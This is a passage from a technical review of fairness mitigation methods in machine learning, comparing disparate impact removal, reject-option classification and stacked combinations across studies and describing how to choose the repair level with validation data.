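The evidence for this is weak. The results without mitigation come from a single pipeline run on three splits of four datasets. The correlation of 0.68 among those 12 results mostly means that datasets with higher F1 scores also had larger gaps, so it is not evidence of a trade-off between methods. The correlation could also have declined because some methods lowered the F1 score without making the predictions fairer.

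### Effects on each group

Most fairness measures record only the difference between groups, so a smaller gap can hide worse results for both. Ghai and colleagues checked each group separately:

| | Privileged group | Unprivileged group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score, no mitigation | 69% | 63% | 6 points |
| F1 score, three methods | 61% | 49% | 12 points |
| Selection rate, no mitigation | about 46% | 34% | 12 points |
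| Selection rate, three methods | about 50% | 44% | about 6 points |

The gap in F1 scores doubled while the gap in selection rates roughly halved. Accuracy fell by similar amounts in both groups, so the accuracy gap stayed at about three points. The F1 score is more sensitive to wrongful approvals when few people have a favourable label, because it ignores correct refusals. That may explain why F1 fell further for the unprivileged group.

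With two methods, the privileged group's selection rate fell slightly and the gap shrank to five points. Adding the third method did not narrow the gap further, but it made the models more lenient overall. The share of people who received a favourable prediction was two points above the original level with two methods and seven points above with three. Ghai and colleagues warn that this increase matters in decisions such as hiring, where the number of places is fixed.

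Mitigation was also more likely to increase wrongful refusals in the privileged group and wrongful approvals in the unprivileged group. Both tendencies generally grew with the number of methods applied.

Narrowing the gap between two groups' error rates can leave one or both groups with a higher rate. On the Adult dataset, Ghai and colleagues looked at 13 pipelines that reduced the difference between men's and women's false negative rates (the share of high earners whom the model classifies as low earners). Only three lowered the rate for both sexes. The other ten raised it for men, women or both, including five that lowered it for women and raised it for men.

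Ghai and colleagues argue that fairness measures should favour methods that close a gap without raising either group's error rate. They also acknowledge the view that the labels themselves reflect past injustice, so matching them less closely is a secondary concern. They do not report results by group for DIR + ROC, so it is unclear how much of this pattern applies to that pair.

### Ten repair levels on one dataset

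In the thesis, Salvi tested only DIR and ROC, but ran DIR at ten repair levels from 0 to 1. The experiments used logistic regression on 32,537 records from Adult, with sex and race as protected attributes in separate experiments. At each repair level, Salvi measured the predictions with and without ROC, and set ROC to target a small SPD.

The results by sex were as follows. The last two rows give the approximate change between no repair and full repair.

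| | DIR without ROC | DIR with ROC |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact ratio | Below 0.8 at every level | About 0.90 |
| SPD | Below −0.1 at every level | About −0.04 |
| Average odds difference | About −0.22 | About −0.01 |
| Equal opportunity difference | About −0.33 | About −0.11 |
| Change in accuracy | −0.007 | −0.003 |
| Change in balanced accuracy | −0.005 | −0.003 |

ROC produced nearly all of the improvement in fairness. DIR alone narrowed the gap in selection rates a little, with smaller gains at higher repair levels, and left the average odds difference and the equal opportunity difference almost unchanged. With ROC in use, raising the repair level worsened the fairness measures by about 0.01 and slightly lowered accuracy. The general trend therefore gives no reason to add DIR to ROC.

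The published disparate impact ratio of 0.90 and SPD of −0.04 are rounded, but together they imply selection rates of roughly 40% for men and 36% for women. Only about a quarter of people in Adult have a high income, so the model must have given many low earners a favourable prediction. Salvi's pipeline with ROC therefore seems to resemble the lenient model in the earlier example.

The results by race were more erratic. Without ROC, accuracy rose by about 0.005 as the repair level increased. Salvi suggested DIR may have removed noise or stopped the model from relying on race, but did not test either idea. With ROC, the fairness measures jumped up and down between neighbouring repair levels.

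### How Salvi chose the best setting

Salvi compared the settings on pairs of measures, one for accuracy and one for fairness. With seven measures of accuracy and six of fairness, there were 42 possible pairs. For each pair, Salvi identified the Pareto front and gave every setting a score:

score = accuracy measure − w × |fairness measure − ideal value|

The ideal value is 1 for the disparate impact ratio and 0 for the other fairness measures. The weight w sets how much fairness counts relative to accuracy. At the default of 1, moving the statistical parity difference (SPD) ten points closer to 0 is worth losing up to ten points of accuracy.

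For almost all pairs Salvi examined, a setting with ROC scored highest. The best repair level was always 0.5 or lower, with or without ROC. Salvi's poster about the project gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the best range for the combination. When Salvi lowered w to 0.3 for SPD and balanced accuracy, the best repair level changed, but a setting with ROC still scored highest.

The thesis details one exception, in which the best setting for the Theil index with balanced accuracy used DIR without ROC. This agrees with Ghai and colleagues, who ranked DIR alone second and DIR + ROC sixth on the Theil index.

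The preference for some repair over none is uncertain, because Salvi ran the experiment once and reports no error bars, and the best setting can be only slightly better than the others. If the repair level had no effect, random variation would still make one of the ten levels the best, and nine times out of ten that level would not be 0. The agreement between pairs of measures adds little evidence, because all the pairs for one protected attribute describe the same few models.

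Salvi also does not mention separate validation data. If ROC's search used the test labels, the results with ROC would look better than they would on new data.

### Why the results seem to conflict

A method can rank low on accuracy and still score high under Salvi's rule. In the lender example, ROC lowered accuracy from 74% to 70% and closed a gap of 40 points. With w = 1, the score rises from 0.74 − 0.40 = 0.34 to 0.70. ROC would raise the score for any w above 0.1, even though it lowers accuracy. Salvi's result mainly shows that ROC closed a large gap with an acceptable loss of accuracy, and Ghai and colleagues' accuracy ranking doesn't take the closed gap into account.

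The two studies may still disagree about the effect of adding DIR to ROC. In Salvi's experiment, going from no repair to full repair lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points when ROC was in use. In the other study, adding full repair dropped ROC from 50th or better to 59th. The two results could match if the pipelines ranked between those positions had almost identical accuracy. Otherwise, accuracy fell more in the second study.

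Ghai and colleagues used full repair, while Salvi's best settings used partial repair. This difference alone cannot explain a larger loss, because Salvi also tested full repair and found only a small loss.

A more likely explanation is that DIR barely worked in Salvi's experiment. Salvi describes applying it to the training data but does not mention repairing the test data. Feldman and colleagues' invented test scores show the effect of leaving test data unrepaired. After full repair, men and women both have a mean score of 475, so a model trained on those scores might approve everyone above 475, which would be half of each group. If the model then received unrepaired scores, it would approve about 77% of women, whose mean is 550, and 7% of men, whose mean is 400. Almost the whole gap would return, and ROC would have to close it.

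If this happened, Salvi's combination was close to reject-option classification alone. Disparate impact removal would have changed the training data enough to lower accuracy slightly, but it would not have closed the gap in the test predictions.

DIR also performed poorly on Adult in a study that did not combine it with ROC. Rashed, Kallich and Eltayeb (2024), in *Analyzing Fairness of Classification Machine Learning Model with Structured Dataset*, applied AIF360's version of DIR with sex as the protected attribute and found that the absolute SPD rose from 0.13 to 0.20. They do not explain the increase.

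How each study prepared its features may also matter. Salvi turned categories into numbers. If DIR then repaired those columns, it ranked people on attributes such as occupation as though the codes had a natural order. Ghai and colleagues had 99 columns for Adult and 402 for COMPAS after preparation, which suggests that most were yes-or-no columns made from categories. Nearly everyone is tied with many others on such a column, so ranks provide little information for the repair to use.

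The versions of ROC may also differ. Ghai and colleagues used AIF360's, whereas Salvi reports writing the post-processing code from scratch. But Salvi's program offers the same three fairness measures as AIF360, so it may follow a similar procedure. The choice of measure can matter enough that *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) tested the three options as separate methods. In Salvi's experiment, the three worked about equally well when the protected attribute was sex, but SPD worked by far the best when it was race.

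Finally, Ghai and colleagues averaged over four datasets, so a loss of 20 points on German Credit alone would lower their average by five points. German Credit is by far the smallest of the four, so ROC's search is most likely to choose poor thresholds there. Salvi used only Adult, where the combination may work better than on the other three.

The existing evidence is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. That would require comparing ROC with DIR + ROC on each dataset, with the test records repaired, the protected column removed and the comparison repeated over many random splits.

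### Later tests of longer combinations

Newer studies include DIR and ROC in larger sets of methods. For example, in *A fairness-focused approach to recidivism prediction*, Farayola, Tal and colleagues (2025) study the combined use of six methods, including both, for predicting whether people will reoffend.

In *Analyzing Fairness of Computer Vision and Natural Language Processing Models*, Rashed, Kallich and Eltayeb (2024) went beyond tabular data and applied four AIF360 methods in sequence. The first was reweighing, which gives training records different weights, and the second was DIR. The third was adversarial debiasing, which trains a model so that a second model cannot infer the protected attribute from its predictions. The fourth was ROC. One task was to predict age group from photographs of faces, and the other was to identify urgent cases in medical reviews from California.

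| Task and pipeline | Accuracy | Fairness measure |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, no mitigation | 70.5% | Theil index 0.586 |
| Faces, DIR alone | 70.9% | Theil index 0.471 |
| Faces, all four methods | 62.8% | Theil index 0.533 |
| Medical reviews, no mitigation | 98.1% | SPD 0.198 |
| Medical reviews, all four methods | 97.5% | SPD 0.202 |

On the face data, DIR alone was both fairer and more accurate than the four methods together. On the medical reviews, the four methods lowered accuracy by 0.7 points and made the SPD slightly larger.

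Neither result shows the effect of DIR + ROC alone, because reweighing and adversarial debiasing also changed the model. Rashed and colleagues also tested the same sequence with ROC replaced by equalized odds post-processing, which changes predictions to bring the groups' error rates closer together. On the face data, this replacement raised accuracy by four points to 66.9% but slightly worsened the Theil index, to 0.546. On the medical reviews, the ROC version was 0.1 points more accurate.

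The face results are also hard to interpret. The task has four age groups, but ROC can only switch predictions between one favourable and one unfavourable outcome, and none of the age groups is obviously the favourable one.

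## Do other combinations of fairness methods behave the same way?

Other combinations can also overcorrect, as DIR and ROC do when the margin is too wide. But not every combination loses accuracy, and a few come closer to parity than either method alone. The experiments show that methods that target the same fairness measure can become redundant, methods that target different measures can work against each other, and some methods make up for each other's weaknesses.

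### How common is stacking?

Hort and colleagues found 70 publications, out of 341, that applied more than one mitigation method. Of these, 26 used several methods at the same stage and 47 used methods at different stages, including three that did both. Their list shows which stages the 47 publications combined:

| Stages combined | Publications |
|---|---|
| Pre-processing and in-processing | 25 |
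| In-processing and post-processing | 15 |
| Pre-processing and post-processing | 4 |
| All three | 3 |

Some of these publications propose one new method with several parts rather than stacking existing ones. For example, one of the three that cover every stage proposes training several classifiers on samples with equal numbers of people from each group and label, then giving each group its own threshold. Fairway, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2020, changes the training data and then tunes the model for accuracy and fairness together.

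Designing the parts of a combination together does not guarantee success. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* compared 17 methods on eight tasks, and the most successful one beat the others in only 30% of scenarios.

### Twenty combinations on criminal records

Farayola and colleagues tested 20 stacks of two or three methods, along with each of their six methods alone and a model with no mitigation. One stack was DIR + ROC, so this is a third test of the pair, after those by Ghai and colleagues and by Salvi. The datasets were COMPAS and RisCanvi, which covers people released from prison in Catalonia in 2015. Farayola and colleagues used full repair and ran each experiment with ten random seeds.

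The table shows some of the results, with SPD as an absolute value. "Equalized odds" here means the post-processing method, not the fairness measure.

| Pipeline | RisCanvi: SPD | RisCanvi: accuracy | COMPAS: SPD | COMPAS: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.059 | 72% | 0.250 | 68% |
| DIR | 0.079 | 71% | 0.284 | 67% |
| ROC | 0.079 | 71% | 0.270 | 68% |
| DIR + ROC | 0.023 | 74% | 0.288 | 68% |
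| Equalized odds | 0.016 | 70% | 0.040 | 64% |
| DIR + equalized odds | 0.010 | 74% | 0.032 | 64% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.064 | 71% | 0.053 | 66% |
| DIR + adversarial debiasing | 0.076 | 72% | 0.009 | 67% |

DIR + ROC did not lose accuracy on either dataset. On RisCanvi, it was two points more accurate than the unmitigated model and more than halved the gap, although each method alone had widened it slightly. On COMPAS, accuracy held steady but the gap grew from 25 points to 29, so that result does not show that the pair can reach parity without losing accuracy.

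ROC alone also failed to narrow the gap on COMPAS. Farayola and colleagues set it to reduce differences in error rates instead of the SPD, but those differences stayed large too. This may be because they coded reoffending as 1. If the software took 1 as the favourable outcome, Black defendants would have seemed to be favoured already, and ROC cannot directly correct a gap in that direction.

### When a second method repeats the work of the first

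Nagireddy, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Function Composition in Trustworthy Machine Learning*, tested nine stacks on seven datasets with six types of model. None of the stacks included DIR. Their pre-processing methods were reweighing and a method called learning fair representations, which re-encodes the data to hide the protected attribute. They followed these with in-processing and post-processing methods, including ROC.

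The effect of adding another method depended on how much of the gap remained. These results are for XGBoost, a model that combines many decision trees:

| Disparate impact ratio before mitigation | Ratio after pre-processing | Effect of adding another method |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | Below 0.8 | ROC raised the ratio every time, but the other methods did not help |
| Below 0.6 | Close to 1 | Often overcorrected and disadvantaged the privileged group |
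| Above 0.6 | Usually close to 1 or above it | Usually little effect |

The overcorrection in the middle row resembles the one in the lender example, where ROC widened the gap in the opposite direction after a full repair. But Nagireddy and colleagues fitted each method to the output of the one before, so an outdated margin is unlikely to be the cause here. Refitting may not be enough to prevent overcorrection, so a developer should check the result on separate data.

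In Nagireddy and colleagues' examples, mitigation lowered performance on both COMPAS and Adult. The loss was larger on Adult, where the ratio started below 0.3 and one method was not enough to raise it to 0.8. They also found that explanations of individual predictions generally reflected the model's behaviour less faithfully as more methods were added.

A stack can also look successful because its last step produces nearly all the improvement. In *A Multi-Stage Framework for Bias Detection and Mitigation in AI-Driven Recruitment Systems*, Assafuah, Turner and colleagues (2026) first reweighted and resampled the data, then trained the models with a penalty for unequal results, and finally chose a separate threshold for each group. They present the framework as a hiring tool but tested it only on the Adult income data. The table shows the disparate impact ratio between women and men after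 each step.

| | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After changing the data | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| After training with a penalty | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| After choosing group thresholds | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Training with a penalty undid part of the improvement from changing the data. Assafuah and colleagues describe the drop for logistic regression as deliberate, because they wanted to leave most of the correction to the thresholds. They chose the thresholds that minimised

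gap in true positive rates + 0.5 × gap in selection rates + 5 × max(0, 0.80 − disparate impact ratio)

The last term heavily penalises any ratio below four-fifths but doesn't penalise ratios above it, which may be why two of the three ended up just over 0.80.

They did not test the same threshold search on the original models, so it is unclear whether the earlier steps helped. The closest comparison is with ThresholdOptimizer, a method in Microsoft's Fairlearn library that only sets group thresholds:

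| | Disparate impact ratio | Gap in true positive rates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, three steps | 0.81 | 0.044 | 77.9% |
| Logistic regression, thresholds only | 0.96 | 0.152 | 79.4% |
| Random forest, three steps | 0.80 | 0.071 | 80.4% |
| Random forest, thresholds only | 0.98 | 0.084 | 79.8% |
| Neural network, three steps | 0.86 | 0.084 | 77.5% |
| Neural network, thresholds only | 0.95 | 0.189 | 80.0% |

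Thresholds alone came closer to parity with all three models and were more accurate with two of them, which is consistent with the theory of group thresholds. The three-step version had smaller gaps in true positive rates, but its search penalised those gaps, whereas Assafuah and colleagues set Fairlearn's method to equalise only selection rates. The smaller gaps may therefore come from the different target rather than the additional steps.

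### When methods work against each other

A later method can undo an earlier method's progress if it targets a different measure. Farayola and colleagues' results on COMPAS include two examples, and in both the last method adjusts error rates, not selection rates.

| Pipeline | SPD | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in false positive rates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.053 | 0.115 | 0.085 | 66% |
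| Adversarial debiasing + ROC | 0.079 | 0.037 | 0.033 | 68% |
| DIR + adversarial debiasing | 0.009 | 0.028 | 0.067 | 67% |
| DIR + adversarial debiasing + equalized odds | 0.038 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 66% |

Both error-rate gaps shrank each time, but the SPD grew. Whether the additional method was worthwhile depends on which measure matters for the decision. Nagireddy and colleagues advise developers to choose compatible measures for all stages. For example, if ROC uses the disparate impact ratio, an earlier in-processing method should target equal selection rates, not equalized odds.

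Combining two methods can worsen fairness even when both target the same measure. DIR is meant to bring selection rates closer together, and Farayola and colleagues set exponentiated gradient reduction (EGR) to do the same. On RisCanvi, the gap in selection rates (SPD) was 0.059 without mitigation, about 0.08 with either method alone and 0.135 with both.

DIR also weakened EGR in a much larger dataset. Kennedy, Farayola and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Healthcare AI*, used 376,357 records from an Irish healthcare organisation to predict which members would give negative feedback. They divided members into ten groups by race, sex and age, and compared white men aged 65 or over with each of the other nine groups. They tested DIR, EGR and equalized odds post-processing alone and in every combination, using XGBoost.

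The table shows the average size of the SPD across the nine comparisons, with each group weighted equally, and the lowest disparate impact ratio for any group.

| Pipeline | Average SPD | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| DIR | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| EGR | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| Equalized odds | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| DIR + EGR | 0.08 | 0.79 |
| DIR + equalized odds | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| EGR + equalized odds | 0.03 | 0.98 |
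| All three | 0.08 | 0.78 |

Kennedy and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that using several stages works better than using one. EGR alone nearly closed the gaps. Adding DIR roughly doubled the remaining gaps and raised the average F1 score only from 93% to 94% of its original value, possibly because they turned categories into yes-or-no columns, which DIR cannot repair well.

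Adding equalized odds to EGR reduced the average SPD slightly. However, Kennedy and colleagues evaluated the pipelines with equalized odds on a different part of the data, so the improvement may not be real. Used alone, equalized odds hardly changed even the error-rate gaps it should correct. Kennedy and colleagues classed all nine other groups as unprivileged, and if the method adjusted them as a single group, large differences between them could have remained.

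### When a second method helps

A second method is most useful when the first leaves a large fairness gap that the second can correct. For example, ROC helped when Nagireddy and colleagues added it after pre-processing had left the ratio below 0.8. ROC also improved fairness on Adult, German Credit and US mortgage data when it followed grid search reduction, an in-processing method that trains several classifiers with different penalties and keeps one.

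The same two methods overcorrected severely on Bank Marketing and on a survey about bank accounts in Africa. The model for the African survey was quite unfair to begin with, so a large initial gap doesn't guarantee that adding ROC is safe.

Farayola and colleagues found that DIR sometimes helped other methods even where it was ineffective alone. On COMPAS, adding it to adversarial debiasing cut the SPD from 0.053 to 0.009 and raised accuracy by a point, but on RisCanvi it made the SPD slightly worse. Adding DIR to equalized odds reduced the SPD on both datasets and raised accuracy on RisCanvi from 70% to 74%. This gain is surprising because DIR alone lowered accuracy on RisCanvi, and Farayola and colleagues do not explain it.

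They looked for the Pareto front across accuracy and four fairness measures. DIR + adversarial debiasing + equalized odds was the only stack they placed on it for both datasets. But their list for COMPAS leaves out DIR + adversarial debiasing, which belongs on the front by their own definition because it had the smallest SPD of all, so a stack's absence from the list is not a reliable reason to rule it out.

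Mitigation methods can also be combined with ensembles, which pool the predictions of several models. Nagireddy and colleagues cite earlier work by Feffer and colleagues at IBM, which found that ensembles made the effects of mitigation more consistent across different random splits of the data. Adding another mitigation method may not provide this consistency.

### How much could be chance?

Even single methods are hard to tell apart. Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi (2026), in *FAIR-CARE*, compared 12 methods, including DIR and ROC, across six types of model and seven healthcare datasets, but did not test any stacks. After correcting for the number of methods compared, they found no significant difference between most of them. For example, most differences in performance between post-processing methods were too small to distinguish from chance.

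Ranked by the number of fairness measures satisfied, DIR was last or joint last among the five pre-processing methods in every category of dataset. ROC ranged from joint second to joint last among the four post-processing methods. Criscuolo and colleagues mostly used default settings and gave some methods less data. ROC, for example, did not converge on the largest dataset, so they gave it at most 5,000 of the 73,450 records and only five features. A method's low rank may therefore partly reflect how they ran it.

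Comparisons of stacks have the same problem and are usually tested less. Farayola and colleagues report accuracies from 64% to 68% for their 20 stacks on COMPAS, but not how much the results varied between seeds. If each average had a random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point, 20 equally accurate stacks would typically span almost four points. Chance is less likely to explain why all the stacks with equalized odds scored 66% or lower while the others scored 66% or higher.

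Adding reweighing to EGR + ROC left every published figure unchanged on both datasets, and the same happened when Farayola and colleagues added it to two other stacks. Reweighing should normally change at least a few predictions, so the weights may never have reached the later methods, in which case these three stacks provide no evidence about reweighing.

Assafuah and colleagues found a statistically significant improvement over the unmitigated models across five random seeds. This does not show that three steps work better than one. To test that, they would have to compare the full stack with its best single step, using the same target and data splits.

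The choice of methods is also narrow. Defrance and colleagues point out that researchers often compare new methods with a small set of established ones, mostly from 2016 to 2019. Most of the methods in the combinations covered here also date from 2019 or earlier, so newer methods may combine better or worse.

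## How should the repair level be chosen?

A developer has to choose the repair level (λ) by experiment, because λ sets how far the features move, not how much the decisions change. In the lender example with a threshold of 0.5, λ = 0.4 moves every score 40% of the way to its fully repaired value but changes no decisions. The SPD stays at −0.40 until λ reaches 0.5, then jumps to 0. With a threshold of 0.45, the SPD shrinks to −0.20 when λ passes 0.25 and to 0 when λ passes 0.75. A repair level of 0.6 therefore closes the whole gap at a threshold of 0.5 but only half of it at 0.45.

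The same thing happens with real data. Full repair of the Adult dataset gave a disparate impact ratio of 0.94 in del Barrio and colleagues' logistic regression test, but less than 0.8 in Salvi's.

The effect of λ on accuracy varies too. Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) ran DIR with several classifiers in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*. Support vector machines were consistently more accurate when the researchers divided people into two groups, such as white and non-white, than when they kept every category. They suggest that the repair preserves more information when each group is larger.

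### Three ways to choose

A developer can take the smallest λ that meets a fairness limit, take the λ with the best weighted score of accuracy and fairness, or plot the Pareto front and let a person choose from it. The table shows invented validation results for a lender that uses DIR alone. The score is accuracy − w × |SPD|, as in Salvi's thesis.

| λ | Accuracy | SPD | Score, w = 1 | Score, w = 0.3 |
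|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.0% | −0.18 | 0.640 | 0.766 |
| 0.2 | 81.7% | −0.14 | 0.677 | **0.775** |
| 0.4 | 80.2% | −0.10 | 0.702 | 0.772 |
| 0.6 | 78.8% | −0.06 | **0.728** | 0.770 |
| 0.8 | 76.4% | −0.04 | 0.724 | 0.752 |
| 1 | 76.0% | +0.05 | 0.710 | 0.745 |

The smallest acceptable λ is 0.4 with a limit of ±0.10 and 0.8 with a limit of ±0.05. Choosing the smallest acceptable λ changes the data as little as possible and suits a lender whose regulator or internal policy already sets a limit. However, this rule ignores accuracy, which does not always fall steadily as λ rises, so a slightly higher λ might meet the limit and make fewer mistakes. Perrone, Donini and colleagues avoid this problem in *Fair Bayesian Optimization* (2020) by searching for the most accurate setting within the limit.

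The weighted score is best at λ = 0.6 when w is 1 and at λ = 0.2 when w is 0.3, because at the lower weight narrowing the gap by one point is worth only 0.3 points of accuracy. The right weight also depends on the fairness measure, since the same decisions can be much further from parity on the disparate impact ratio than on the SPD.

A weighted sum of accuracy and SPD never selects λ = 0.4, whatever the weight, but a limit of ±0.10 on SPD does. Going from 0.2 to 0.4 loses more accuracy per point of SPD improvement than going from 0.4 to 0.6, so any weight on SPD high enough to justify the first step also justifies the second. Wei and Niethammer (2020) show in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* that many fairness methods amount to a weighted sum of this kind. Those methods can miss reasonable compromises in the same way.

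Data alone cannot determine how to weight predictive performance against fairness. Simões and Correia (2026), in *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML*, gave performance a weight of 0.8 and fairness 0.2 because those weights gave the best trade-off in preliminary experiments, but calling one trade-off the best already assumes a view of how much fairness is worth.

The Pareto front in the table contains every level except λ = 1, which is both less accurate and further from parity than λ = 0.8. A manager could see that the final two-point improvement in SPD, from λ = 0.6 to 0.8, lowers accuracy by 2.4 points, and decide whether that is acceptable. *The Price of Fairness* (Haas, 2019) proposed a framework that uses such fronts to find the best level of fairness for a given situation. According to Salvi's summary, Haas tested it on German Credit with a support vector machine,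 comparing the unmitigated model with reweighing, ROC and a fairness-aware classifier. ROC did best on both SPD and the Theil index, but Haas did not combine it with a pre-processing method.

The rules can also be combined. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, a 2026 paper on hiring models, tries a range of fairness weights and finds the Pareto front on validation data. It then discards settings whose error exceeds a set tolerance. The tolerance allows some extra error because the labels are biased.

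### Choosing λ and the margin together

When ROC follows DIR, the smallest λ that meets the limit will usually be 0, because AIF360's search can nearly always find a threshold and margin that bring the SPD within ±0.05 on the data it uses, even without a repair. DIR is therefore worth adding only if it makes the final decisions more accurate at a similar SPD, or improves another measure the developer cares about.

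The following procedure tests this:

1. Choose the fairness limit, the accuracy measure and the selection rule before looking at any results. Then split the records at random into training, validation and test data, for example 60%, 20% and 20%, with a similar mix of groups and labels in each.
2. Learn the repair from the training data. Apply that same mapping to the training and validation data at each λ from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1.
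3. Drop the protected column and train a new classifier at each λ.
4. At each λ, use the new classifier's validation scores to search for ROC's threshold and margin.
5. At each λ, also find the best single threshold without ROC, using the same accuracy measure.
6. Compare the 22 results and apply the selection rule. They include the unmitigated model (λ = 0 without ROC) and ROC alone (λ = 0 with ROC).
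7. Run the chosen combination once on the test data, and report that result.

The second step needs software that stores the repair. AIF360's version does not, but FairLib's *Disparate Impact Remover*, another Python version of DIR, does.

ROC should not use the training scores, because a flexible model can produce far more confident scores for records it was trained on. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, demonstrates this with Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, which also sets group thresholds. On a dataset of maths students, a random forest classified every training record correctly. Thresholds fitted to those records widened the gap in selection rates from 0.235 to 0.363, while thresholds fitted to held-out records reduced it to 0.007. The test set probably had only about 80 students, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the same thing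 happened on a medical survey with 15,830 records. The gap in that survey rose from 0.089 to 0.253 with training records and fell from 0.086 to 0.037 with held-out ones.

Held-out data did not always give a smaller gap. With logistic regression and gradient boosting, which fit their training records less closely, Narla found smaller improvements in all four comparisons. This may be partly because holding back a quarter of the training data left fewer records to train the model.

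Using a single threshold in the fifth step makes the comparison fair. Narla compared models at their default threshold with versions whose thresholds maximised balanced accuracy, and notes that the measured loss of accuracy therefore combines the effects of two changes. A developer who compares ROC with a classifier at the default threshold of 0.5 would have the same problem.

The comparison should include the unmitigated model because correcting a small gap can make it larger. In Narla's tests, the thresholds widened the gap in three of the four cases where it started below 0.05. The largest of these increases was from 0.009 to 0.031.

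The procedure still uses the same validation data to set ROC's thresholds and to choose λ, so the results with ROC will look slightly too good. A developer with plenty of records can instead fit ROC on half of the validation data and compare repair levels on the other half. If the chosen combination then does badly on the test data, the developer would need new records to test the runner-up fairly, because the test data would already have influenced the choice.

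### How chance affects the choice

The measured SPD is only an estimate, because a different sample of people would give a different result. Its standard error, the typical size of this random variation, is approximately

√( r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₀(1 − r₀)/n₀ )

where r₁ and r₀ are the two groups' selection rates and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people in each group. The table applies this to a large test set and to a 300-person German Credit test set with about 57 people aged 25 or under. The last two columns assume that the errors follow a normal distribution.

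| | Standard error of the SPD | Chance that a model with a true SPD of 0 falls outside ±0.05 | Chance that a model with a true SPD of −0.10 falls inside ±0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people per group, rates near 0.5 | 0.022 | 3% | 1% |
| German Credit by age, rates near 0.7 | 0.067 | 46% | 22% |

On German Credit, the standard error is larger than the limit, so nearly half of perfectly fair models would fail the test and more than a fifth of models with a ten-point gap would pass. When selection rates are near 0.5, a developer would need about 770 people in each group to measure the SPD to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

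*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows the same problem in models trained and evaluated on 20 random splits of COMPAS. One small group's SPD violated a fixed limit in about half of the splits, while a test based on confidence intervals gave the same answer every time. However, such a test is more likely to be consistent for a small group because the group's wide interval will often include parity even when a real gap exists.

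Trying many settings makes the problem worse. Eleven repair levels with AIF360's 5,000 combinations of threshold and margin give 55,000 candidates. Some will meet the fairness limit or have high accuracy on the validation data only by luck, and the search tends to select them. Most candidates are nearly identical to others, so there are far fewer than 55,000 independent chances of a lucky result, but the selected candidate will still tend to do worse on new data.

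Choosing the most accurate of even eleven repair levels can overstate how accurate that level is. With 300 validation records and an accuracy of about 75%, the standard error of accuracy is 2.5 points. If all eleven levels were equally good and their errors were independent, the best-scoring one would on average look four points more accurate than it was. In practice the difference would be smaller, because every level is tested on the same people and most decisions don't change from one level to another.

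For that reason, it helps to look only at the people whose decisions differ. Suppose λ = 0 and λ = 0.4 disagree about 20 of the 300 people, and λ = 0.4 is right about 12 of them. It is then 1.3 points more accurate, but the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points, so the developer has no good reason to prefer it. When several levels are this close, the lowest is a sensible choice because it alters people's records the least. Salvi's finding that levels of 0.5 or below did best calls for the same caution because it comes from a single run.

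Repeating the comparison over several random splits of the training and validation data shows how stable the choice of λ is. Friedler and colleagues tested DIR and other methods on ten random splits of each dataset and found that the same method's fairness varied widely between splits. They recommend that researchers report results over a moderate number of splits. If the best λ is 0.2 on one split and 0.9 on the next, the data do not support either choice.

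Fairness results also vary with the training sample and the random seed. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) found that models trained on different samples could have roughly the same overall error but very different error rates within groups, so stable accuracy does not guarantee stable fairness. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) found that on Communities and Crime, which had 400 test records, changing only the random seed altered two fairness measures about as much as changing the method did. On the paper's larger datasets, the method mattered more than the seed.

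### Automated search

A developer can easily test eleven values of λ by hand. Automated search becomes more useful when the classifier has settings of its own, because the best λ may depend on them.

Lale, a Python library for building and tuning machine-learning pipelines, includes AIF360's versions of both methods. Its optimiser can vary DIR's repair level anywhere from 0 to 1, but it cannot vary ROC's settings. Instead, ROC runs its own search each time the optimiser fits it. This suits stacking, since ROC gets a new threshold and margin for every repair level.

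ROC in Lale also has a setting called repair_level, which can be confused with DIR's. In ROC it sets the fairness limit, so a value of 0.9 allows an SPD between −0.1 and 0.1. In DIR, a value of 0.9 means λ = 0.9, which doesn't limit the SPD.

Perrone and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation, which learns from earlier trials which settings to try next. Their method keeps two statistical models, one that predicts accuracy and one that predicts unfairness. It chooses the next setting by maximising

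expected improvement in accuracy × probability of meeting the fairness limit

It uses only the second factor until it finds a setting that meets the limit. On Adult, with a limit of 0.05 on the SPD, it found a good setting for a random forest five times faster than random search. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which optimised only accuracy, could get stuck among accurate but unfair models. Methods that searched for the whole Pareto front found better fronts overall but did worse within the limit, because they tried many settings that were too unfair to use.

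Perrone and colleagues used the search to tune two in-processing fairness methods, and it usually found good settings faster than random search. They did not test DIR or ROC, but the search could tune λ in the same way.

Their results also show why a test of DIR needs a well-tuned baseline. On recidivism data, changing only a random forest's ordinary settings reduced the SPD from 0.13 to 0.04 and lowered accuracy from 69% to 67%. If a developer tunes the classifier at λ = 0.5 but uses default settings at λ = 0, any improvement may come from the tuning.

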